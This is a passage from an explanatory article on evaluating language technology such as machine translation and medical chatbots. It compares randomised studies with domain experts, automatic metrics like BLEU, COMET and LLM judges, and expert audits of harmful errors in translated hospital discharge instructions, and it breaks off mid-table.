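# Evaluating language technology with randomised studies of domain experts

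## Kinds of evaluation and what randomisation adds

Language technology is software that produces or interprets human language, such as machine translation, automatic summarisation and chatbots. Developers mostly evaluate it with automatic metrics, which are scores that a program computes for the output, and with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for comparing systems. Hospitals, courts and police services now use it in work where a wrong word can injure someone. The people who act on the output there are often domain experts, people trained in the relevant profession. An error causes harm only if they fail to catch it, and randomised studies with domain experts measure how often that happens.

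An emergency physician who knows no Chinese may need to give written discharge instructions to a patient who reads only Chinese. Most US hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, but they often have no way to order a written translation on the spot, according to *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, and many clinicians turn to machine translation. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example, a sentence about seizures and the drugs to take for them. Google Translate's Chinese version gave the diagnosis as "seizure of seizure" and turned one of the medicines into "Clonazepam-am-bridge". Bilingual physicians rated the result life-threatening. A physician who cannot read Chinese has to decide whether to give the patient the translation without being able to check it.

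### Three levels of evaluation

Intrinsic evaluation measures the quality of the output itself, using a metric or human raters. For the discharge instructions, a program could compare the Chinese text with a professional translation, or bilingual clinicians could mark its errors. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a hospital's medical translators reviewed machine translations into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese, and found no harmful errors in those by ChatGPT-4. Such findings are useful for choosing a tool, but this kind of evaluation does not involve the physician's decision.

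Extrinsic evaluation measures how a system changes what its users do on a test task. For example, Mehandru and colleagues showed 65 physicians translations already known to be safe or dangerous, asked whether they would give each one to a patient, and counted the right decisions.

Impact evaluation measures how a deployed system changes outcomes. A hospital would use the translation tool for actual discharges and then track patients' medication errors and unplanned return visits, both of which are more common among patients with limited English. Almost nobody has done this in emergency care. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 papers on language technology for emergency departments and found one that collected data alongside live care and none that reported deployment in an emergency department's workflow. Only 11 added any human judgement to their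 automatic scores.

Evaluations at different levels can give different results. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* reports a London study that randomly gave Bengali- or Sylheti-speaking adults either a machine translation or a professional translation of a booklet on cancer treatment. The machine version contained 11 errors that changed the meaning and the professional version contained one, so an intrinsic evaluation would have favoured the professional version. Yet readers of the two versions were equally likely to understand what the treatment was meant to achieve (odds ratio 0.99). This is weak evidence that the errors were harmless, because only 19 of 121 readers understood that point, which would make any benefit from a better translation hard to detect.

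Two studies by Francesco Moramarco, compared in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2026), illustrate the step from extrinsic to impact evaluation. In 2022, Moramarco and colleagues had clinicians listen to mock consultations with an actor and timed how long they took to correct computer-written summaries. In 2024, Moramarco timed the same work with a deployed system and real patients. Over seven months, 20 clinicians spent 9% less time editing the computer's summaries than they had earlier spent writing their own, with slightly fewer mistakes. Reiter thinks the saving may be too small to cover the tool's cost. This was a before-and-after study, so the 9% also includes the effect of anything else that changed between the two periods, such as staffing, the mix of patients or practice with the records software.

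### What chance assignment does

To say that a tool caused a change is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the tool. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the standard statement of this problem, building on work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the number of right decisions a physician would make with some aid for checking translations, and Y(0) is the number the same physician would make without it. The effect of the aid on that physician is Y(1) − Y(0). Here are invented figures for four physicians who each judge ten translations.

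| Physician | With the aid, Y(1) | Without it, Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| B | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| D | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | +2 |

Researchers never see this whole table, because a physician makes each decision either with the aid or without it, and the other number is always missing. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a fourth grader takes a new arithmetic course for a year, and nobody can learn how the child would have scored after the same year on the old course. *Causal Inference* (2025) therefore describes the whole subject as a missing data problem.

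Researchers can estimate an average effect over many people, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], by using some people to estimate the first term and others to estimate the second. The estimate then depends on who is in each group. Suppose the physicians choose for themselves, and the two who find the task hard, C and D, take the aid. They average 5.5 right decisions, while A and B average 7.5 without it. The aid appears to reduce right decisions by two when it actually adds two on average, because without it C and D would have averaged five fewer than A and B.

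If a lottery decides which two of the four physicians get the aid, there are six possible assignments, and the differences they produce are +6, +3, +2, +2, +1 and −2. Their average is +2, which is the true effect. The lottery is unrelated to skill, caution or experience, so over repeated draws it favours neither group. This holds for traits nobody recorded as well as for those on the questionnaire, and *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) gives this balance as the reason why a plain difference between group averages is enough in a randomised experiment. The guarantee applies only across repeated draws, though. A single draw with four people can give a difference anywhere from −2 to +6, and only larger groups narrow that range.

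The control group does not get the system under test, and what it gets instead affects the result because, as Holland points out, an effect is always relative to some alternative. A translation tool may look excellent compared with no written instructions and poor compared with a professional translator. The control group must also actually go without the tool. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on how access to an AI system changes human performance. The paper lists easy access to chatbots for the control group, and models that change halfway through a study, among the problems that make the comparison less clear.

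In a between-subjects design, each participant works in only one condition, and the researchers compare different people. In a within-subjects design, each participant works in every condition, so a cautious physician is compared with herself. This removes a lot of the noise from differences between people, but researchers must then assume that working in one condition does not affect how a person works in the next, an assumption they avoid by randomising people to a single condition. A physician who has already seen a sentence may well judge it differently the second time, with or without an aid. Researchers often vary the order of the conditions for this reason.

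An A/B test is a between-subjects experiment on live users, usually visitors to a website. Reiter describes one from 2016 in which Russell and Gillespie randomly showed 88,106 visitors to an online shop either generic machine translations of customer reviews or translations from a system customised for the shop. The customised system raised the share of visitors who bought something by 8.7%. The study combined impact evaluation with randomisation. Measuring the outcome took little extra work because the shop already recorded every purchase, whereas harm from a wrong discharge instruction is not recorded automatically.

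### Why the participants should be professionals

Students or online workers would be much easier to recruit than domain experts. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which covers methods for explaining a model's decisions, distinguishes three kinds of evaluation that also apply to language technology. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary participants do a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a stand-in measure instead of people. The paper recommends matching the evaluation to the claim. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) applies this rule to software that supports diagnosis, recommending that evaluators ask doctors to diagnose with it and compare the results with a reasonable baseline.

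Someone without medical training can notice that a sentence in the discharge instructions reads oddly but may not know that a garbled drug name matters more than a garbled greeting. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues make the same point about raters in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*: they may need clinical knowledge to tell whether a mistranslation is dangerous. Professional translators would also be unsuitable as participants, because they can read the output and the physician cannot. The physician's position is common. In a survey of 2,520 UK public service professionals that Carpuat and colleagues cite, 33% had used machine translation at work, and few had formal training in it.

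The principle is to test whoever makes the decision, who is sometimes a member of the public. *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026), a short history of how researchers test systems that generate text, cites an experiment by Bean and colleagues on health questions. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to write replies to instructions, did well when they received a written scenario directly and when another model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often explained themselves confusingly.

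### The STOP trial

Experiments of this kind came late to language technology and never became routine. Reiter counts 25 papers at the 1990 international conference on natural language generation, none with a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. By 2010, automatic metrics were standard in the wider field, and human evaluation was unusual at its main conferences. Between those dates, Reiter and colleagues at the University of Aberdeen ran a full clinical trial of a text-generating program.

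The STOP program wrote personal letters urging people to quit smoking. Each smoker filled in a four-page questionnaire about habits, worries and intentions, and the program chose the content of the letter from the answers, using rules devised with experts on smoking cessation. *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports the medical results. The researchers wrote to 7,427 patients of six general practices, and 2,553 smokers took part. Computer-generated random numbers assigned each smoker to one of three groups, which received the tailored letter, a fixed letter, or only a note of thanks. The fixed letter was essentially what STOP produced from a blank questionnaire, tidied by hand. Having two control groups allowed the trial to test separately whether a letter helps and whether tailoring adds anything.

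After six months, 154 people said they had stopped smoking. The researchers asked them for saliva samples, and laboratory tests confirmed 89 of their claims. Anyone who dropped out or whose claim could not be confirmed counted as still smoking.

| Group | Confirmed as having stopped | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 30 of 857 | 3.5% (2.3% to 4.7%) |
| Fixed letter | 37 of 846 | 4.4% (3.0% to 5.8%) |
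| No letter | 22 of 850 | 2.6% (1.5% to 3.7%) |

The fixed letter did best, and tailoring showed no benefit. Randomisation happened to place more heavy smokers in the tailored group than in the fixed-letter group, but the tailored letter still did no better after adjusting for this. The intervals are wide enough to allow a small advantage for tailoring, though there was no sign of one large enough to justify the software.

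The tailored letters looked better on softer measures. Among those who answered the follow-up questionnaire, 64% of the tailored group remembered their letter, against 46% of the fixed-letter group, and 29% against 19% had kept it. A team that asked only such questions could have reported a success. The answers are also not fully reliable, since about a fifth of the no-letter group said they remembered a letter on quitting that nobody had sent them.

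Reiter, Robertson and colleagues report in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* that the trial cost about £75,000 and took 20 months. They acknowledge that it could not show why STOP failed. Perhaps receiving a doctor's letter matters and its content hardly does, or perhaps a questionnaire captures too little of a smoker's life. The tailoring rules may also have been wrong. They followed a popular theory of behaviour change and put practical advice on how to quit in only about a third of the tailored letters, while every fixed letter had it. Smaller, cheaper studies are better at distinguishing between such explanations, and the team ran several to supplement the trial. They also note that AI researchers seldom publish negative results.

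### How rare impact evaluation is

Twenty-four years later, Reiter looked for successors to STOP in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics and related conferences, which held 105,850 papers on 12 March 2025. He first read the abstracts of all 122 papers in the industry track of one large 2024 conference, and the full text wherever an abstract suggested impact. Ten of these papers gave numbers on the effects of a deployed system. He took search terms such as "deployed" and "A/B test" from their wording, and added "clinical trial" and two names for before-and-after studies. A search of titles and abstracts across the whole archive returned 537 papers, of which 41 met the same criterion. Four of the ten industry papers used none of the search terms, and adding them brought the total to 45.

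That is 0.04% of the archive. Reiter's best guess at the true share is 0.1%, within a range of 0.05% to 0.2%, because his search terms missed four of the ten papers he could check. Correcting for that miss rate alone gives about 0.07%, so his guess is somewhat high. The ten papers all came from a single track, so the correction could be off, but impact evaluation would still be uncommon under any plausible error.

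Of the 45 studies, 37 were A/B tests, six only observed users of the system without a comparison, one was a before-and-after study, and one, STOP, was a clinical trial. Only 14 papers gave their impact study at least half a page with a table or figure. Reiter deliberately excluded medical journals, which do publish trials of language systems, because he wanted to know what language researchers themselves do. His count therefore describes practice in one field rather than all the evidence. Studies with real users also seem rare in newer work. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) looked at 31 papers on personalising language models from the association's 2025 conference and found that two ran online studies with real users, while 18 had a language model judge the output.

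Some of the barriers Reiter names are practical. An impact study takes time and money, and it needs a partner who can deploy the system, measure its effects and allow publication. Companies have less trouble with this, which may be why 32 of the 45 papers came from industry tracks. Many researchers and doctoral students have also told him that they were never taught how to do impact studies. He gives most weight to the culture of the field, which developed around comparing many systems on one shared test set. In live use each system usually meets different users, so the results do not allow that kind of comparison, and authors who have real-world figures often report them only in a paragraph after the metric scores. Reiter does not want an impact study in every paper, and exempts theoretical and exploratory work. However, someone who helps assess AI systems for part of the UK's National Health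 Service told him that the lack of proper effectiveness studies, ideally randomised trials, is a major barrier to deploying such systems there.

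## Automatic metrics and benchmarks: what they measure and what they miss

Machine translation is the best field for learning what automatic metrics measure, because its researchers regularly compare their metrics with human ratings. They use three kinds of metric: counts of the words a translation shares with a reference translation, scores from models trained to imitate human raters, and judgements by a general-purpose LLM.

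### Word overlap

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002, and researchers still report it. The program compares an output with a reference, which is a translation of the same text by a professional. It counts n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four it computes a precision, pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it, so repeating a correct word does not help. The score is

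BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the output. Without it, a system could get a high score by translating only the easy words.

In this example, the reference is the instruction "You should not take aspirin while you are taking this medicine", with English standing in for the patient's language. Here are two possible outputs.

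| | "You should take aspirin while you are taking this medicine" | "Do not take aspirin while you are on this medicine" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pairs matched | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Runs of three matched | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Runs of four matched | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| BLEU | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The first output reverses the doctor's instruction to the patient, yet it gets the higher score. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set before applying the formula. Pooling reduces the effect of chance differences in wording, but it also means that one missing "not" lowers the score even less. A related score, chrF, counts runs of characters instead of words, which is fairer to languages with many word endings, but the missing word would still barely change the score.

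The score also depends on the reference translation. In *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used BLEU, chrF and one similar measure to score six tools on two invented palliative-care summaries. They hired an accredited translation service to write the references, but learned that it had drafted the Arabic ones with AI before a translator revised them. A tool could therefore score higher because its output resembled the AI draft. They treat their results as a feasibility check and call for human oversight and metrics designed for medicine.

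### Learned metrics

A learned metric is a model trained to predict human ratings. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe the widely used COMET-22. It starts from a network already trained on text in many languages. The network converts the source, the output and the reference into three vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of each text. Further layers combine the vectors into a single score. During training, the developers adjust the network until its scores come close to the scores people gave translations in earlier years.

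Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, so COMET can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. It will give a low enough score to a translation that reverses an instruction only if the ratings it was trained on included enough errors of that kind and the raters marked them down heavily.

Some learned metrics score a translation without a reference, which is called quality estimation. A hospital could compute only this kind of score for new discharge instructions, because no reference translation exists yet. COMETKiwi, which is related to COMET, compares the output with the source alone. In Mehandru and colleagues' experiment with physicians, a quality estimator often missed the most dangerous sentences.

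### Language models as judges

The newest approach is to give an LLM the source text, the translation and some instructions, and ask it for a score. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, use about the simplest version, in which the LLM judge scores each segment (a sentence or short passage) and does not have to name any errors or justify the score. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's translation team, presents a more elaborate version called TransRubric, in which the judge lists each error with its type and severity before giving a score from 0 to 100.

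LLM judges can also score work other than translation. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 long professional tasks, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note, with checklists that experts wrote or approved. A legal summary has to give the cause of action and the remedy sought, for example. For each checklist item, an LLM extracts the relevant content from the answer, and a judge compares it with the content of an expert's reference. The best of 11 models, all since superseded, scored 26.8%. The models often put incorrect content under the right headings, which a coarser score could have missed.

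A known concern with using models as judges is that they may favour their own writing, and Tencent's figures are consistent with this. TransRubric averages the scores of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When translating with extended reasoning, that model ranks first on Tencent's general translation tests under TransRubric but fourth under a different judge, although the top scores from that judge are less than a point apart. This does not prove favouritism, but a hospital comparing products would do well to choose a judge from a company whose products are not being compared.

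### How researchers test a metric

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual comparison of metrics. Many systems translate the same texts, people rate the translations, and the organisers check how well each metric agrees with their ratings. In 2025, most raters marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). For two language pairs, raters used a scheme called MQM, which generally deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

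A metric's agreement with human ratings can be measured at two levels. At the system level, the metric should rank translation systems as people do. WMT measures this with soft pairwise accuracy, which scores each pair of systems and averages the scores. If the human ratings make it 98% certain that system A is better than system B, but the metric's scores make it only 60% certain, the pair scores 1 − |0.98 − 0.60| = 0.62. At the segment level, the metric should pick the better of two translations of the same passage. For 2025, WMT measures this as the share of such pairs on which the metric's preference matches the human one, including ties. For 2026, it uses the correlation between differences in the metric's scores and differences in the human scores.

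| Score | 2025, systems | 2025, segments | 2026, systems | 2026, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (overlap) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU, a variant of BLEU (overlap) | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 (learned) | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 (learned, no reference) | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| Leading general LLM as judge (no reference) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

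The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues and cover 14 language pairs. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the 2026 figures, which cover eight pairs. The leading judge was GPT-4.1 in 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026. The numbers can be compared within a column but not between years, because the languages and the segment measure changed.

In 2025 the LLM judge was the best at ranking systems but worse than simple character counts at ranking single passages. Lavie and colleagues called the strength of the old metrics surprising and could not fully explain it. A year later, LLM judges were best at both tasks. But a correlation of 0.736 accounts for only about half of the variation in the human score differences. For a physician with one sheet of instructions, an assessment of that sheet is much more useful than knowing that the system is good on average.

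The 2025 comparison also included a deliberately handicapped metric that scores the translation without the source or the reference, so it can measure only how the text reads. Its segment score was 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1 and COMETKiwi. Apparently much of the agreement at this level can come from fluency. This metric would not detect a missing "not" in a fluent sentence. Research teams that wrote tests to expose weaknesses in metrics found that metrics could give good scores to fluent text with irrelevant content and did poorly at telling major errors from minor ones.

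A metric becomes less useful once developers start optimising for it. When Lavie and colleagues excluded translation systems tuned to metrics, COMET-22's agreement with human rankings of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed. In their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers of the translation contest warned that their ranking, which used automatic scores, might favour systems that produce several candidate translations and use a metric to choose among them. They said human evaluation was more reliable and based the official ranking on it.

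All these figures describe particular kinds of text, and agreement between metrics and people does not carry over reliably to other material. The 2025 test set consisted of news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts, and the rating scale does not mention clinical harm. For translation between Spanish and Esperanto, *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that learned metrics agreed with people fairly well in both directions, whereas BLEU was close to random in one of them. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026), which uses a classic Chinese novel, found extremely weak correlations on single passages for all four metrics it tried. *XQ-MEval* (2026) built translations of controlled quality in several languages and found that metrics scored some languages differently from others at equal quality, so a hospital that requires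 the same minimum score for Spanish and Vietnamese may be applying two different standards.

### Agreement with experts

Few validation studies use people who know the subject. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) is an exception. It correlated several metrics with the scores of experts who marked the errors in 60 translations of the ancient physician Galen. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words by their vectors, had the highest correlation, at 0.75. The correlation was 0.60 for COMET and 0.32 for BLEURT, a learned metric. Squaring these correlations shows that the three metrics account for 56%, 36% and 10% of the variation in the expert scores.

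The correlation for BERTScore may also overstate how good the metric is. It fell to 0.43 when the researchers correlated ranks instead of raw scores. Such a drop often occurs when a few very bad translations produce most of the correlation. A metric can separate those translations from the rest but still rank the rest poorly, and users would notice the very bad ones without a metric.

LLM judges look better on medical summaries. In *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026), models wrote the conclusions of 81 medical reviews from the abstracts of the underlying studies. A panel of three LLMs scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one. For 20 of the reviews, three people with medical or biological training also scored each conclusion, and their scores had a correlation with the panel's as high as 0.81. However, the nine annotators were pharmacists, biologists and holders of master's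 degrees in biohealth, with about two years' experience, and none was listed as a physician. They also rated the output of only two closely related models.

Some studies check a model judge against another model. Ruan and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with Gemini 2.0 Flash on four tasks and found near-perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The choice between those two judges therefore matters little. But two models trained on much the same text can miss the same errors, and only an expert's reading would reveal them.

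### How a good score can hide a dangerous error

A metric can correlate highly with human ratings and still miss harmful errors. For example, a metric might agree exactly with human raters on 995 of 1,000 translated instructions, with scores on those 995 averaging 80 points with a standard deviation of 15. In the other five, the translation dangerously reverses the doctor's meaning, and the raters give 10 points while the metric gives 90. The correlation over all 1,000 instructions would still be 0.93, higher than any metric achieved in the studies above.

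The same thing happens when researchers average scores to compare systems. Suppose two systems each translate ten instructions, and expert raters apply the MQM deductions without error.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without errors | 9 | 2 |
| Minor errors, 1 point each | 0 | 8 |
| Major errors, 5 points each | 1 | 0 |
| Average deduction per sentence | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A hospital that chose between the two systems by average score would buy System A, even though it is the dangerous one. System A's only error is omitting the "not" before "take aspirin", while System B's eight errors are clumsy phrases that any patient would understand.

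Raising the deduction for major errors above eight points would reverse this result, but no fixed number works in general. If the test grows to 1,000 sentences, and A makes one dangerous error while B has a clumsy phrase in every tenth sentence, the deduction for the dangerous error has to exceed 100 points for B to rank higher. It makes more sense to count dangerous errors separately, though recognising them usually takes a domain expert. Many scores don't weight errors at all. A missing "not" lowers a BLEU score as much as any other word missing from the same position. *ExpertLongBench* scores a clinical note on 29 equally weighted checklist items, so a wrong item lowers the score by the same amount whether it concerns a drug dose or a date.

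Average scores can also be high when errors are common. An earlier Tencent translation model scored between 88 and 92 out of 100 on a standard test set. When the team ran it on 5,000 samples from real use, 56% of its translations contained at least one accuracy error. The two results don't contradict each other, because the texts were different, but a buyer who saw only the test scores would probably not expect so many errors.

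Finally, automatic scores don't measure whether users catch a system's errors. The risk depends on both how often the system makes dangerous errors and how often users miss them. Suppose two systems summarise consultations, and each makes a dangerous error in 1% of its summaries. Doctors catch 90% of the first system's errors, which are obvious nonsense, but only 20% of the second's, which read well. Dangerous errors then enter the record in 0.1% of the first system's summaries and 0.8% of the second's. A metric that is sensitive to fluency might even score the second system higher.

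### Models alone and people using them

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much users affect the performance of LLMs. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they all agreed on the right response. The options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

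The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could consult an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which one it was. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose one of the five responses, and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected 600 answers per group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

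| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with an LLM chose the right response about as often as the control group, but the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group. Testing the models alone would have suggested a useful product, but the randomised comparison found no benefit over an ordinary web search.

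The transcripts show where the models' knowledge failed to reach users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with over 90% when they received the full scenario. They often lacked important information, which the user's first message left out in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at choosing the correct ones. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, although only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

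Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no deduction for wrong guesses. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several would have an advantage. This does not affect the comparison with the control group, because its members answered the same questions in the same way.

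Bean and colleagues then asked whether cheaper tests could have predicted the result. They started with MedQA, a popular benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and selected 236 questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to the scores of the people who had used the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%.

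The second candidate was simulated users. In 300 conversations, an LLM played the patient, with instructions to describe the symptoms in plain words and ask one of the three models for help. These simulated patients did better than real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right response 57.3% of the time. Their choices were also oddly uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

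A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people struggle with. The researchers tested this by regressing the real scores on the simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients do ten points better on one scenario than on another, real people do too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a response, with wide margins of error, and close to zero or negative for naming conditions. A developer who used these simulations to find the difficult scenarios would mostly have picked the wrong ones. Simulated patients that leave out details, as real people do, might predict the difficult scenarios better.

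The participants were members of the public, so the size of the loss does not carry over to domain experts. A physician would know that a sudden onset matters and would be better at choosing among the suggestions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will also do better. Only a test with people could establish whether today's models have closed the gap.

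### When a score is enough

The age of those models is also an argument for automatic metrics, which take minutes or hours to compute. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and the results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. A developer who changes a system every week cannot wait over a year for each result. Money was a smaller obstacle, since the participants cost £2.25 each and under £3,000 in total, although physicians would cost far more.

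BLEU costs almost nothing to compute, and LLM judges cost more but much less than human raters. Garland and Berger scored all of WMT's 2026 test data, in every language, with 68.2 million tokens of input and 10.7 million of output (a token is a word or part of one). Developers can also avoid sending sensitive text, such as patient records, to an outside company. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) found in *CompactQE* that open models small enough to run in-house ranked translation systems about as well as the large commercial ones.

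Automatic scores are also more repeatable than human ratings. Tencent had ten annotators, all with degrees in English, rate 651 translations from 0 to 100. The ten ratings of a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. When the task was to pick the better of two translations, TransRubric agreed with a panel of experts 59.9% of the time, while the average annotator did so 54.7% of the time, even though the experts had started from the annotators' ratings. A small panel of raters without special expertise is therefore not a gold standard. However, ten runs of one judge will agree more than ten different people, and they can all repeat the same mistake.

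A score is enough for some decisions. Developers can use it to detect that an update broke something, because both versions are tested on the same texts and most of the metric's biases cancel out. A score can also rule a system out. Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in their benchmark's abstracts before giving them to the models. Every model wrote a coherent but false conclusion, and scores fell from between 2.5 and 3.2 out of 5 to about 1. This result shows, without a trial with physicians, that such a system is unsafe with unreliable sources.

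Metrics are also enough when a program can check the property that matters. For example, a translation that damages a formatting tag can crash a video game, but a script can check every tag. A translation agency can also use scores to choose the best first draft, because a professional who reads both languages will correct it before anyone acts on it. The physician with a Chinese discharge sheet has nobody to correct the translation, so a good score justifies only the next test, in which someone qualified looks for errors that could hurt a patient.

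## Experts rating system outputs for error and harm

In an audit, professionals read a sample of a system's outputs and judge whether each one is accurate and how much harm it could do to someone who acted on it.

### Grading harm

For their experiment, Mehandru and colleagues asked three bilingual physicians to grade Google Translate's Chinese versions of 28 sentences from discharge instructions. The physicians used a five-step scale and considered what a patient who read only the translation would understand. The table gives an example for each step. The first comes from *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019), whose raters gave it the lowest grade on a similar three-step scale.

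| Clinical risk of the translation | English original | Translations with this grade, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | "You were seen in the ED today for your weakness and difficulty speaking" | 11 |
| Mild | "Be sure to avoid taking NSAIDs (ibuprofen, naproxen) and Aspirin for pain" | 8 |
| Moderate | "Please try to drink fluids to make sure you are hydrated today" | 6 |
| High | "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | 2 |
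| Life-threatening | The diagnosis of seizures with the garbled drug name | 1 |

In the first example, the Chinese version sent the patient to the "education department" instead of the emergency department, an odd error that doesn't change what the patient has to do. In a far more serious example from Khoong and colleagues, a doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning that the patient should stop taking it until a kidney specialist gave advice. The Spanish and Chinese versions both told the patient to keep taking it, and the raters judged both translations life-threatening.

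Other audits use different scales. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) rates severity from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect on care) and counts scores of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful, although a 3 means only that the error delays care. A translation that turned "changes in sensation" after surgery into "changes in poetry" scored 2. A harmful-error rate depends partly on where the researchers put the cut-off, so rates from different audits are only roughly comparable.

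### From sentences to leaflets

Khoong and colleagues used Google Translate to put 100 sets of instructions that emergency clinicians had typed for their patients, 647 sentences in all, into Spanish and Chinese. Human translators turned the results back into English, and two clinicians independently graded each sentence, with a third settling disagreements. In Spanish, 53 sentences were inaccurate, and 15 of those (2% of all sentences) could have caused significant harm. In Chinese, 125 were inaccurate, and 50 (8%) could have caused significant harm.

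Those rates are now out of date, but the study also recorded which sentences were mistranslated. In the Chinese translations, the odds of a harmful error were 3.1 times higher when the English contained a spelling or grammar mistake and 2.4 times higher when it contained medical terms. Clinicians' typing mistakes were therefore partly to blame, though an English reader would have understood the text anyway.

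A patient receives a whole leaflet, however, and one harmful sentence may be enough to injure them. If each sentence has probability p of a harmful error, and errors occur independently, a leaflet of n sentences contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten sentences this gives 18% when p is 2%, and 57% when p is 8%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a leaflet full of abbreviations and convoluted sentences will probably contain several errors. When errors cluster, fewer leaflets contain any. The share of leaflets affected could be as low as 2% or 8%, if all the errors fell in the same few leaflets, or as high as 20% or 80%, if no leaflet had more than one. Khoong and colleagues' Spanish results show some clustering. Eleven of the 15 harmful sentences came from instructions written above an eighth-grade reading level, which supplied only 248 of the 647 sentences.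 The same formula gives a 36% risk for a ten-sentence leaflet written above that level and 10% for an easier one.

Martos and colleagues counted errors both ways, so their results allow a more direct check. They took 34 leaflets from a children's hospital in Seattle, had professionals and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator translate each one into four languages, and divided the text into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. The table compares the number of leaflets with a clinically impactful error to the number the formula predicts, assuming every leaflet is of average length.

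| Translation | Sections with an impactful error, of 148 | Leaflets predicted, of 34 | Leaflets observed, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
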